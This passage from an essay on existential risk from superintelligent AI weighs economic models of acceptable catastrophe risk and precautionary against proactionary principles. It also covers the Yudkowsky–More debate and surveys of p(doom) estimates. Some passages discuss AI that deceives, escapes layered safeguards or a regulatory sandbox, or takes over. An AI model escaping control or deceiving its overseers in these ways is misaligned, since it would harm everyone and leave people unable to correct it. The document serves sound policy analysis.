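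### Why another model gives 0.28 per cent

Growiec and Prettner (2026) reach a far more cautious result in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They consider an AI that takes over the economy's main decisions and raises growth from 1.75 to 30 per cent a year, but may immediately wipe out humanity. They set γ at 1.5, in line with most estimates of how people treat risk, and discount future welfare by 3 per cent a year. In their model, a planner should deploy the AI only if the chance of extinction is below 0.28 per cent. With logarithmic utility, the limit rises to about 45 per cent.

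The 0.28 per cent depends heavily on how they measure welfare. Their figures correspond to setting today's consumption at about 47,000 times the level at which life stops being worth living. On that scale, people are already so close to maximum welfare that growth can add almost nothing, and a year of life is worth more than 400 years of consumption. Jones values a year of life at six years of consumption, based on the estimates that American policymakers use. Using his value in their model, with everything else unchanged, raises the acceptable risk to about 16 per cent.

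When γ is 2, Jones's scale implies that life is not worth living on less than about $5,700 a year, a seventh of average American consumption. Much of the world's population has less than that. Growiec and Prettner's scale implies that life would be worth living on about a dollar a year. Both implications are hard to believe, and the choice between the scales changes the threshold more than tripling the rate of growth does.

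Discounting also produces another odd result. Growiec and Prettner find that the same planner would accept an AI that was certain to cause extinction, provided the extinction was 196 years away. At a 3 per cent discount rate, welfare 196 years from now counts only 0.28 per cent as much as welfare today, so losing everything then is as bad as a 0.28 per cent chance of losing it now. A longtermist would reject the discount rate before accepting that bargain. Growiec and Prettner note that with no discounting, a future in which humanity never dies out has infinite value, which no finite future can match.

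### How much is safety worth?

The planner in these models can only take the risk or refuse it. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that someone will build advanced AI anyway and asks how much people should pay to make it safer.

He starts with Covid-19. The United States gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP, through reduced economic activity, in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3 per cent. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least that large. American agencies value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head.

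How much people should spend depends on how far spending reduces the risk. In Jones's main case, there is a 1 per cent risk of extinction in ten years' time. No amount of spending can remove more than half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years, several times what most countries spend on defence. This would cut the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent.

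Nobody knows these numbers, so Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different values. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. It was at least 1 per cent in about two-thirds of the simulations and zero in the other third, mostly where the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. In the main case, the best level would be zero if the risk were 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent. Jones has no data on how well safety spending works, so his result is best read as a reason to study its effectiveness.

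These calculations give no weight to future generations. If people also cared about one future generation as large as the present one, the best level of spending in the main case would rise from 15.8 to 29.5 per cent. A longtermist should want to spend more than a selfish person, but both should want to spend far more than the world does now, if Jones is roughly right about how much the spending would reduce the risk.

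Growiec and Prettner's planner would give up still more. Even with logarithmic utility, it would be worth sacrificing 87.5 per cent of consumption every year, forever, to avoid a 10 per cent chance of immediate extinction. This is less extreme than it sounds because, in an economy growing by 30 per cent a year, consumption would return to its starting level in about seven years.

One drawback of safety work is delay. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* estimates the resulting loss for an AI company that first puts all its computing power into safety research, then resumes development while still using its spare capacity for safety. In the paper's main scenario, this plan reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75 per cent to 8 per cent. Customers lose everything the company would have provided in the first two years, but only 13 per cent of the value of its services over five years.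 The scenario relies on the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, about how fast and how dangerous development would be.

### Can faster growth make the world safer?

Jones assumes that his planner faces no risk if AI stays off. Trammell and Aschenbrenner object that the world already has dangerous technologies, and further progress may be the way to make them safe. Aschenbrenner summarizes his earlier work, *The Risks of Stagnation*, as showing that "it is stagnation that is risky and it is growth that leads to safety".

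The first part of the argument is that faster progress shortens the period of risk. Suppose humanity must pass through a stage of technology that carries a 0.2 per cent risk of catastrophe each year. If this takes 100 years, the chance of getting through is 82 per cent. If progress is twice as fast, it takes 50 years and the chance is 90 per cent. Stopping halfway would be the worst choice, because the risk would continue every year and catastrophe would eventually be almost certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returned the world to 1924. Life might be safer for a while, but humanity would then have to go through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

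As people get richer, they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose, so they will sacrifice more for safety. Risk may therefore rise while a society is poor and fall once it is rich, as some economists think pollution does. Faster growth may raise the risk in any given year, but it also brings the safe period closer, so there are fewer dangerous years.

The effect is modest in the paper's example. If the yearly risk is now about 0.1 per cent, jumping ten years ahead raises the chance of long-term survival by about 0.7 percentage points, from about 65 per cent.

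It also depends on three conditions. First, extra money must lose value quickly enough as people get richer (γ must be above 1). Otherwise, the risk will never fall fast enough for humanity to have any chance of surviving indefinitely. Second, spending the proceeds of growth on safety must be able to reduce the risk. Aschenbrenner warned in his original paper that catastrophe may be unavoidable if risk rises too steeply with the size of the economy. Third, all technologies must speed up together, because faster progress can make things worse if dangerous technologies arrive sooner but safeguards don't.

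Another condition is that governments respond sensibly. Carl Shulman's criticism, raised in a forum discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, is that the earlier model treats existential risk policy as a decision the whole world makes together. Real countries and companies compete, and each bears only part of the harm from a disaster. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that the danger from AGI depends on market structure and institutions as well as on the technology. They also find that giving every company more resources always brings AGI sooner but can raise or lower the chance of doom.

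Harris reports that David Thorstad had a different complaint, that the 2020 model made risk depend on how much people consume, although the worst dangers seem to come from technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner have since rebuilt the model so that risk depends on technology, and they think the new version withstands his criticism.

The argument is weakest for AI itself. It works for state risks such as nuclear war, but the first superintelligence is a transition risk, and building it ten years earlier does not shorten any period of danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that the effect of speed on this kind of risk is unclear, and that stopping could avoid it altogether. Speeding up AI alone is also very different from speeding up everything at once, so someone could accept their case for economic growth and still want to slow AI down.

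### Giving future generations full weight

The thresholds so far assume a discount on the future, which gives little weight to people who will live centuries from now. If AI brings only wealth, removing the discount makes the planner more cautious. Later generations would be rich anyway through ordinary growth, so AI would mostly benefit earlier ones, while extinction would take everything from all of them. Even for infinite wealth, the acceptable risk falls towards zero as the discount disappears, which is again the longtermist conclusion.

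If AI also lengthens life, the result reverses. When Jones reduced his net discount rate from 1 per cent to slightly below zero, with γ at 2, the acceptable risk for infinite wealth and half the death rate rose from 30 to 91 per cent. Every future generation would live longer, so giving those generations more weight increases the total benefit.

However, much of the gain behind the 91 per cent figure consists of additional people, because Jones keeps the birth rate fixed and a lower death rate therefore makes the population grow faster forever. In his second example, the same number of people are born each year but they live twice as long, and the acceptable risk falls to 50 per cent.

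In Houlden's extension, the acceptable risk is 25 per cent. He separates the weight a planner gives to future generations from the impatience people feel about their own later years. Suppose all generations count equally, but each person discounts their own future by 1 per cent a year. With a death rate of 1 per cent, a life is worth 1/0.02, or 50 discounted years. Halving the death rate makes it worth 1/0.015, or about 67. The original life is worth three-quarters as much as the longer one, so a planner could risk losing a quarter of all such lives to get it.

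Houlden also relaxes the assumption in Jones's first model that growth stops when the planner switches off the AI. If ordinary growth of 2 per cent continues instead, the best time to run the AI in the nearly logarithmic case falls from 37 years to 15. He also considers a six-month pause that cuts the yearly risk from 1 per cent to 0.95 or 0.9 per cent. The pause is worthwhile only if extra money loses its value slowly as people get richer, and the planner either has a low discount rate or gets the larger cut in risk. At best, the pause makes the future about 3 per cent more valuable. Houlden warns against taking the figures too literally.

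Even the 25 per cent figure assumes that the choice is between AI now and no such AI ever. Over a very long future, people would probably find other ways to live longer, or learn to build AI safely. Suppose humanity has a million years ahead, and human lifespans would double within 500 years without the gamble. Only the generations born in those 500 years would gain from going ahead now, and the acceptable risk would fall from 25 per cent to about one in 8,000.

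## Who has to prove their case when a technology might be catastrophic?

A threshold for acceptable risk helps only if people know roughly how likely the catastrophe is, and for AI they don't. Ord estimates the chance at one in ten, while some respected researchers dismiss the danger. Someone still has to decide whether the work goes ahead, and when neither side can prove its case, the decision depends on which side has the burden of proof.

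Stronger forms of the precautionary principle require those who want to proceed with a technology to show that it is safe, while More's proactionary principle requires those who want restrictions to show that they are needed. *Knowing and acting* (Holbrook and Briggle, 2013) describes the practical choice as either fixing problems along the way or resolving them before acting. More's approach has a good record with ordinary technologies, but it is much harder to defend when the first serious mistake could kill everyone.

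### Precaution, weak and strong

The precautionary principle is a family of rules that favour restricting an activity that may cause serious harm before anyone has proved the harm. It emerged in West Germany in the 1970s as part of the response to acid rain and North Sea pollution. Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, counts more than twenty definitions and concentrates on three, ordered from least to most strict.

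The weak form comes from the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), under which governments may not use a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. The rule is modest because it covers only serious threats and measures worth their cost, and it doesn't specify who must prove what.

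The *Wingspread Statement* gives the strong form of the precautionary principle. Thirty-two scientists, philosophers, lawyers and activists signed it at a conference of the Science and Environmental Health Network in January 1998. It covers any threat of harm to health or the environment, doesn't mention costs, and places the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

For the "super-strong" form, Kaivanto quotes the environmental campaigner Brent Blackwelder, who wanted to prevent risky activities until scientific evidence shows that the damage "will not occur". This standard is stricter than the criminal courts' proof beyond reasonable doubt, which doesn't require certainty, and hardly any technology in history would have met it.

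### More's alternative, clause by clause

More drew up the proactionary principle in 2004, after the Extropy Institute held a summit at which participants criticised the precautionary principle. His first draft had seven clauses. More's 2008 version of *The Proactionary Principle* has ten, which come to roughly this:

1. Protect the freedom to innovate. Those who propose restrictions bear the burden of proof.
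2. Use objective methods, with disinterested experts, a devil's advocate and published forecasting procedures.
3. Consider every reasonable option, including doing nothing, and count the opportunities lost by giving up a technology.
4. Listen to everyone who may be affected.
5. Keep the method as simple as the other clauses allow.
6. Set priorities. Threats to human health come before threats to the environment alone, immediate threats before remote ones, and known threats before hypothetical ones. Prefer the measure with the highest expected value, putting more certain threats before less certain ones and irreversible effects before transient ones.
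7. Restrict an activity only if the possible harm is both significantly likely and severe. Discount the harm if people could adapt to it, and keep restrictions proportionate and narrow.
8. Respect differences in values, and let people make their own tradeoffs where possible.
9. Treat technological and natural risks alike.
10. Set a time to revisit the decision.

A supporter of the Rio Declaration could accept most of this, including the duty to revisit decisions. That duty was missing from the first draft of *The Proactionary Principle* but appears in the July 2005 text, and by 2008 More had added that the review must come soon enough for people to correct mistakes affordably. The principle differs from the declaration mainly in where it places the burden of proof and in ranking speculative threats low.

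### Six objections to precaution

In the 2004 draft of *The Proactionary Principle*, More makes six complaints about people who rely on precaution. They imagine the worst a technology could do but assume that refusing it has no disastrous consequences. They neglect established dangers such as infection and famine in favour of speculative ones. They forget that restrictions can do harm, for example by making a country poorer and therefore less healthy. They ignore the benefits of technology and treat nature as benign, although the biochemist Bruce Ames found that nearly all the dangerous chemicals people encounter are natural. They shift the burden of proof by casting innovators as reckless. And they bypass the common law, which makes people pay for injuries they cause according to how foreseeable the risk was; More compares precaution to an injunction that no court has approved.

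In a later essay, More (2010) gives an example of what worries him. When a patient died in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania in 1999, the American drug regulator's response set back research across the country by years. More thinks the regulator could have insisted on better-informed consent or extra safeguards and let the research continue.

These objections are strong against Wingspread and even stronger against Blackwelder. They are much weaker against Rio, because anyone who has to show that a measure is cost-effective must count the harm it does and the benefits it prevents. More knows the difference between the weak and strong forms but considers them all skewed against progress. Kaivanto thinks the weak form is compatible with an equally moderate "innovation principle", since both require regulators to compare the consequences of wrongly blocking a technology with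 those of wrongly allowing it.

### When More's priorities conflict

More's ranking of threats works well enough for pesticides. But suppose a government can afford only one of two safety programmes. One would prevent a chemical leak that is certain to kill 1,000 people next year. The other would remove a one in 1,000 chance that an AI will kill all eight billion of us twenty years from now.

The leak is known, immediate and certain, so three of More's priorities favour dealing with it first. But humanity could never recover from the AI disaster, and preventing it would save eight million lives on average, so irreversibility and expected value favour the programme to prevent it. More does not say which considerations should take precedence. If his list is meant as a ranking, irreversibility comes near the bottom.

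One problem is that he asks for both the highest expected value and priority for the more certain threats. Expected value already accounts for uncertainty, so giving the more certain threats extra weight counts their certainty twice and can reverse the conclusion.

The word "hypothetical" is a bigger problem because human extinction can never move from the list of hypothetical risks to the list of proven ones. A suspected carcinogen can move once enough people fall ill, but after extinction nobody would be left to record the proof. We therefore can't judge how likely extinction is from its place on the hypothetical list.

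Other parts of the principle favour caution here. More would discount harms that people can adapt to, but that discount would not apply to extinction. He also allows restrictions when a harm is both severe and significantly likely, so the case for restricting a technology depends largely on what counts as "significantly". In Prisco's *A conversation with Max More*, he doubts that current AI designs will soon lead to superintelligence, which would make the danger remote as well as hypothetical.

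### Big bang, low bar

The longtermist reply begins with Bostrom and Ord's point that trial and error is useless when the first error is final. The philosopher Huw Price, a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, adds in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before we can safely ignore it.

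Institutions already require a higher standard of proof from the side whose error would be worse. Emergency rooms accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, and criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting innocent people.

Suppose that wrongly blocking a technology would lead to two million deaths. If the technology's worst failure would kill eight million people, blocking it saves lives on average once the chance of that failure exceeds 20 per cent. If the failure would kill eight billion, the threshold drops to about one in 4,000. The argument works without counting future generations, although including them would lower the threshold much further.

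Price was responding to a 2023 editorial in which *Nature*'s editors told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" because AI poses risks today. He thinks people should work on both today's risks and the future danger. He also argues that the editors could not have had enough expertise to dismiss leading scientists with the confidence that a danger of this size requires. He admits that both sides include major figures, but holds that those who want to set the danger aside have much more to prove.

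This is convincing as a rule about which dangers deserve attention. Price goes further and suggests the rate of serious airline accidents, about one per ten million flights, as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could wipe out our species. But a danger can deserve investigation without deserving a ban, and his limit leaves out what people would gain from AI. In Bostrom's and Jones's models, much higher risks were often worth taking.

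Ignoring a technology's benefits leads to absurd safety standards. NASA's managers said they aimed for a one in 100,000 chance of losing a space shuttle, which might carry seven people. To keep the expected number of deaths equally low, a technology that could kill eight billion people would need a risk below about one in 100 trillion. Nobody could show that either building superintelligence or doing without it was that safe.

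### Restrictions can be irreversible too

More answers that standing still has its own dangers, which he considers at least as real as those of progress. In his 2010 essay he argues that precaution tends to perpetuate itself. A government halts research because the risks are uncertain, and the halt then prevents anyone from reducing the uncertainty. People also lose the later technologies that the halted one would have led to.

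Drivers notice when a regulation makes petrol more expensive, but people may never find out what they have lost when an industry never develops. Marginal Revolution's *No Doing, No Learning* (2026) uses the example of nuclear power. The construction cost of early American demonstration reactors fell by 81 per cent between 1954 and 1968, but costs rose by 187 per cent for reactors begun between 1967 and 1972. The increase started years before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which people usually blame for it.

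Some people who fear existential risk accept the general point. Technology Liberation Front's *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022) quotes the astronomer Martin Rees, a co-founder of the centre where Price worked, on "the hidden cost of saying no".

The nuclear example shows that a delay can be long and expensive, but not that the loss is permanent, since countries can still build reactors. Whether a delay counts as irreversible depends partly on whose interests we count. A woman of 75 would probably die before she could benefit from a cure for ageing that arrived thirty years late, though on the impersonal view humanity just gets the cure a little later. A restriction would be as final as extinction only if it lasted for ever, or left us exposed to some other disaster that AI would have prevented.

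Rob Bensinger of MIRI, the institute Yudkowsky co-founded, agrees that this could happen, but *Bostrom Goes Unheard* quotes him as saying that the risk of overshooting is far smaller than the risk of doing too little. A commenter on the same post adds that there are other ways to guard against most other existential risks, such as settlements away from Earth. If so, we should credit AI only with the safety it adds beyond those alternatives.

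### Existential opportunity

More applied his principle to AI in a 2023 essay, *Existential Risk vs. Existential Opportunity*. He opposed a central AI regulator, arguing that precautionary rules forbid trial and error and so reduce learning and benefits. He preferred to hold the creators and users of AI responsible through contracts, insurance and existing liability law, including product recalls.

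The futurist David Wood, who directs a foundation for longevity research, shares More's hopes for AI but not his conclusion. In *The rise of AI*, Wood (2023) objects that More offers only two options, stopping AI out of fear or rushing to get its benefits. He compares the choice to that of travellers who see a lush valley across a dangerous river. They could turn back or plunge in, but they could also look for a safer crossing or build a bridge.

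More replied in a comment that this was a misreading. He said his proposals would slow AI down compared with doing nothing, and that if he wanted speed regardless of the consequences, he would exempt AI companies from liability. That is a fair answer, but he and Wood still disagree about whether a government agency can build Wood's bridge. More thinks agencies have bad incentives and tend to serve the industries they regulate, and he cites America's Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a classic case of harmful regulation. Wood thinks regulators can learn from such failures.

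They also disagreed about how to estimate the danger. More had borrowed eight conditions from Rohit Krishnan's "Strange equation", in Strange Loop Canon's *Artificial General Intelligence and how (much) to worry about it*. To cause a catastrophe, an AI would have to be really intelligent, agentic, able to act in the world, uncontrollable, unique, alien in its morality, self-improving and deceptive. If each condition had an independent 50 per cent chance of being met, the chance of meeting all eight would be about 0.4 per cent.

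But the conditions are probably not independent. If the first has a 50 per cent chance, and each of the others has a 90 per cent chance once the earlier ones hold, the chance that all eight hold is 24 per cent. Not all eight are necessary either, since an uncontrollable AI could be dangerous without being unique. Wood objects that there are many routes to disaster, including hacking, design flaws and unforeseen interactions between AIs, so we should add probabilities. Four independent routes with a 5 per cent chance each would give a 19 per cent chance of at least one disaster.

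More conceded much of this. He said that he had been uneasy about multiplying and that adding makes sense for the full range of AI risks, but he still thought a list of obstacles mostly suited the specific scenario of AI doom.

Wood's most useful suggestion is to distinguish "harm" from "ruin". He would allow trial and error where failures stay local, and require much more care where a failure could be global. This would settle the conflict among More's priorities, but somebody would have to decide in advance which technologies threaten ruin. That decision is open to More's first complaint about precaution, that its supporters can imagine a worst case for almost anything.

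Wood has since argued that one way to reduce the risk from AI is to fund experiments on rejuvenating middle-aged mice. This could help because, in Bostrom's models, people who can expect to live longer have much less reason to hurry AI development.

### Is existential risk an un-transhumanist idea?

The sociologist Steve Fuller goes much further than More. In a 2015 essay for IEET, the institute that James Hughes directs, he called Bostrom's conception of existential risk "rather un-transhumanist in spirit" because it treats risk as a threat instead of an opportunity. Fuller's model is Herman Kahn, the American strategist who planned for life after a nuclear war. The war never came, but research into communications that could survive an attack helped to produce the internet. Fuller also complains that Bostrom draws too sharp a line between humans and machines, when the two might merge.

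In his second essay for IEET, from 2016, Fuller compares existential risk to Pascal's wager, in which the threat of hell makes it rational to believe in God however unlikely his existence seems. Fuller thinks humans are too weak to build anything that could kill everyone and that they can recover from whatever mistakes they make. He would rather prepare society to rebuild after a catastrophe that killed a quarter or half of the world's population.

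Preparing to rebuild is sensible, and it would help with the disasters that Bostrom calls endurable. But Fuller's case against existential risk assumes that nothing we build could kill everyone, which is the point in dispute. The comparison with Pascal is also weak, since his argument is meant to work for even a tiny probability, and Ord's estimate of one in ten for AI is not tiny. The Cold War is a questionable example of success, given how close the submarine B-59 came to firing a nuclear torpedo.

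Fuller's description of Bostrom as precautionary now looks dated. In his 2026 paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says that we have to choose "between different risky trajectories", which is close to what More has said since 2004. Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* describes the paper as a "striking evolution" in his thinking, but the change is smaller than it seems, because Bostrom had already recommended in 2002 that superintelligence come early.

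### Training a more capable AI

Suppose a company plans to train an AI model with ten times the computing power it used for its last one. Nobody can test the new model before it exists, so the available evidence is tests on the previous model, forecasts of the new model's abilities, and experience of how well safety methods have carried over from one model to the next.

| Rule | Who must provide evidence | What they must show | If the evidence is inconclusive |
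|---|---|---|---|
| Weak precaution | Not specified, but in practice the government | A credible threat of serious or irreversible damage, and a measure worth its cost | The government can still act |
| Strong precaution | The company | That training is safe, to an unspecified standard | Restrictions apply |
| Super-strong precaution | The company | That serious harm will not occur | No training |
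| Proactionary principle | Whoever wants a restriction | Significant probability and severity, after counting the benefits lost | Training goes ahead |

Under the weak rule, a government might cite dangerous abilities in the previous model as grounds for requiring outside testing at several stages of training. It would have to show that the tests are worth the delay, but would not have to prove that the new model will be dangerous. Under the strong rule, the company would need evidence that its methods of control will still work on a more capable system. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) is closer to the strong rule and argues that we should "close the gates" to AGI and superintelligence.

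Under More's rule, a critic who wanted to stop the training would have to publish a forecast of the danger, have disinterested experts examine it, and estimate what people would lose, such as through delayed medicines. The critic would also have to explain why a narrower measure wouldn't be enough and say when the decision would be reviewed.

The company has most of the evidence. Future of Life Institute's *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026) stresses that the developers of the most powerful models have exclusive control over the models' design. Critics could fail to prove their case simply because they couldn't see the test results. A reasonable compromise would require the company to disclose what it knows, even if those who want a restriction still have to persuade the regulator.

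Kaivanto offers another compromise, which is to wait and monitor when the losses from wrongly blocking a technology and from wrongly allowing it are not too far apart. In a "regulatory sandbox", a company can experiment for a limited time and on a limited scale while the regulator watches. This allows the learning by experiment that More wants and limits the damage, provided that a failure stays inside the sandbox. With a model capable of escaping human control, the regulator would need to know before the experiment began whether a failure would stay inside.

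More's own safeguard is liability after the event. The legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan notes that tort law, which covers compensation for injuries, already largely governs advanced AI because there is so little regulation in advance. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) reports a dozen lawsuits against OpenAI over alleged harms including wrongful death. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 call for a pause in AI training, is an unexpected ally for More here, since it also wants state liability law to treat AI models as products. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) considers liability a critical tool but warns that courts may be slow and leave victims uncompensated.

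Liability works best for harms that a company can afford to pay for. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion has a new model with a one in 1,000 chance of killing everyone. At $10 million per life, the expected harm is $80 trillion. Even if courts still existed to award damages, the company could lose no more than it owns, so its expected liability would be at most $1 billion. It would have little financial reason to spend more than that on removing the danger. If a regulator waited for proof of harm, the proof would come too late to protect anyone.

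## Do the two sides disagree about values or about forecasts?

Anyone who acts on a danger before it is proven has to rely on a forecast, and forecasts about AI differ enormously. Yudkowsky and More disagree about AI mostly because they expect different things to happen, rather than because they want different things. But many estimates of the risk lie between 5 and 50 per cent, and in that range people who agree about the odds can still disagree by decades about when to go ahead.

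### A debate among old friends

Yudkowsky, More, Sandberg and Vita-More debated AI online for Humanity+ on 9 January 2026, without a moderator. Vita-More (2025), in *AI and Human Change*, had invited people to hear "four longtime friends with different views". They are a good test case because all four came from the Extropians list and already agreed that ageing is bad and that a machine could outthink us.

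Yudkowsky argued that nobody can make a "black box" superintelligence safe. According to *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026), a written summary of the recording, More asked whether this applied only to today's language models, and Yudkowsky said that any opaque system would cause much the same problems. He said that learning to read its thoughts would not be enough, and compared it to playing a game against an alien whose mind you can read, but who is smarter than you and keeps getting smarter.

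He also denied that an AI with many goals would be safer than one with a single goal. He compared it to Bill Gates, who wants many things but still won't give you a billion dollars. We would fare just as badly with an AI that had a thousand objectives if none of them were friendly to us.

This argument depends on the word "none". Developers try to train their systems to care about people, or at least to behave as if they do, and the two sides dispute whether any of that would last once a system became far more capable than us. Yudkowsky doubts that we could tell. He has more hope for making humans smarter, since many people start out friendly and we could check whether they stayed that way. Mindplex's reviewer, who describes himself as firmly pro-AI, replies that people are black boxes to one another too. They are, but we have a lifetime's experience of other people, and our brains are similar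 enough to theirs to help us guess what they are thinking.

More did not claim that the risk was zero. He argued that refusing to build AGI would also lead to deaths, and that only a worldwide authoritarian regime could prevent AGI. He also asked why AIs with different starting points and training would all turn against humanity, when some might settle for less or compromise. And he doubted that language models would lead to superintelligence, because they were running short of good training data and had done nothing truly novel. The claim about novelty stopped being true in October of that year, when OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. Retraction Watch reported that they contained solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems.

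Sandberg, a neuroscientist who worked for years at Bostrom's institute, took a position between the two. He thinks human brains are also messy systems with unclear and changeable goals, and that layers of imperfect safeguards might make AI safe enough even though nobody could prove it safe. People call this the Swiss cheese model because each safeguard has holes, and a failure gets through only where the holes in all of them line up.

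If there are five layers, each stops nine out of ten dangerous failures, and the layers fail independently, only one failure in 100,000 gets through. But if 1 per cent of failures exploit a weakness that all the layers share, adding more layers can't reduce the share that gets through below 1 per cent. A superintelligence trying to escape would presumably look for such a weakness. Sandberg conceded that the layers would eventually fail, and said the practical question was whether we could build enough of them. He thought AI might fall somewhere between nuclear weapons, which need control from above, and computer viruses, which antivirus companies and friendly hackers keep in check.

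Vita-More called for "bilateral alignment", in which humans and AI accommodate each other and people give some consideration to what the machines prefer. She argued that AI systems express preferences, and that this may be enough to give them moral standing whether or not they are conscious. She said that all relationships need some slack, and that people stop trading with someone who takes all the gains. On her Human+ AI Project page, she also accuses Yudkowsky of treating a possibility as an inevitability and of relying on metaphors that leave out the feedback and oversight real systems have.

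Her comparison with trade works as long as an AI needs something from us. If it could take what it wanted more easily than it could bargain for it, our generosity might get us nothing in return. Whether that will happen is a matter of forecasting, but whether an AI's preferences matter morally is a question of values. Someone who thinks they do matter has a reason for restraint even towards an AI that poses no danger.

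### The same odds, different values

*Four Thinkers, One Question* quotes Yudkowsky telling the others, "I think we have factual predictive differences here, not value differences." We can test this claim by giving two judges the same forecast but different values.

The first judge holds a person-affecting view and uses the life-years model from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. The second holds an impersonal view and uses Binder's rule, with a background extinction risk of 0.1 per cent a year. Both expect safety research to remove a tenth of the remaining risk from AI every year. The first should launch once that risk has fallen to about 19 per cent, and the second at about 0.9 per cent. The first judge's waiting times below are Bostrom's, and the second's follow from Binder's rule.

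| Risk of catastrophe if launched today | Person-affecting judge | Impersonal judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Wait 7 months |
| 5% | Launch now | Wait 16 years |
| 20% | Wait 8 months | Wait 29 years |
| 50% | Wait 9 years | Wait 38 years |
| 99% | Wait 16 years | Wait 44 years |

At a 1 per cent risk, the judges hardly disagree. At 99 per cent, both refuse to launch today, though they would wait for different lengths of time. The person-affecting judge would refuse even without concern for future generations, because launching immediately would give people now alive an average of 14 more years, compared with 40 if nobody ever launched.

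If the risk is 20 per cent, the person-affecting judge wants to launch before the end of the year and the impersonal judge wants to wait a generation, even though they agree about every fact in the model. The gap is even larger if research is slow. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by only 1 per cent of its current level each year, the person-affecting judge should launch now and the impersonal judge should wait 170 years.

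Yudkowsky's remark is therefore believable when applied to himself and More. More's own concern for people dying of old age would count against an early launch if he came to think catastrophe was nearly certain. Yudkowsky also wants humanity to build superintelligence one day, so he would have little reason to keep people waiting if he came to think the risk was 1 per cent. Their forecasts are so far apart that any difference in how much they value future people would hardly show in their positions.

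There is an odd exception when the risk is 99 per cent and research makes no progress at all. The person-affecting judge should then never launch, but in Binder's model the impersonal judge should launch immediately, since waiting only adds background risk and a 1 per cent chance of a secure future is better than none. That conclusion assumes there is no other way to make humanity safe, and Yudkowsky thinks there may be one. In the debate he suggested that a hundred "extremely paranoid" uploaded humans could carefully modify one of themselves, see what changed, and work their way up to solving alignment. If that had even a 2 per cent chance of working, the impersonal judge should prefer it to launching.

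Forecasts about what a pause would do matter as much as forecasts about AI. The computer scientist Mark Miller, who also debated Yudkowsky, has long-term goals similar to Yudkowsky's, according to Lifeboat Foundation's *ASI Risks*, but opposes a ban. He thinks a pause would make it more likely that a single superintelligence dominates the world, which he considers the greatest danger. *Eliezer Yudkowsky vs Mark Miller* describes him as wanting to decentralise power and preserve human institutions as AI develops. If Miller changed his mind about the effects of a pause, he might well support one without changing his values. Even Häggström qualifies his description of accelerationism as "abhorrent" with "given the present circumstances", which suggests that his judgement could change with the facts.

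### What people estimate

In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher's resignation brought "p(doom)", the insiders' term for the probability of an AI catastrophe, to a much wider public. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's Alignment Science team, backed him and gave his own estimate of the risk of extinction. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* lists Hubinger's estimate alongside older ones by the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and others. Irving (2026), a former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, gives a much higher figure in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*. The highest estimate here, by Marcus Williams of OpenAI, is second-hand. The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman, who is sceptical of such predictions, cites a press report of it in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026).

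The largest group surveyed is a 2023 sample of AI researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares their answers with those the audience at a Harvard event gave to a similar question before the event began. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields, surveyed its attendees.

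| Who | Estimate | Of what |
|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Median 5%, mean 16% | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI, no date |
| 59 summit attendees, February 2026 | Median 25%, mean 34% | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, from any cause |
| Harvard audience | Median about 50% | Extinction or severe disempowerment from AI |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | Over 10% | Extinction within a decade |
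| Hinton | 10–20% | Extinction from AI |
| Irving, October 2026 | About 50% | Everyone dying because of smarter-than-human AI |
| Williams, September 2026 | 70%, reportedly | Extinction within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown |

These figures can't be averaged. Williams's is conditional on nobody slowing AI down, while the summit's covers all risks, including nuclear war. Dario Amodei's often-quoted 25 per cent was for things going "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction.

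Who was sampled also affects the results. People seldom become leaders in AI safety unless they already think the danger is serious, and the 59 are only those who agreed to let the organisers publish their answers. One critic guessed that the kind of people invited account for about 30 per cent of thinking on the subject. The Harvard audience chose to attend a talk about AI risk. AI researchers are a less selected group, but their answers are three years old, and they may have their own reasons to think well of their work. There seems to be no comparable survey of transhumanists, so nobody can say whether More's or Yudkowsky's view is closer to what most of them expect.

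*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) posed the researchers' question to 241 models from 33 developers. The models learned from what people have written, so their agreement adds little to the human estimates.

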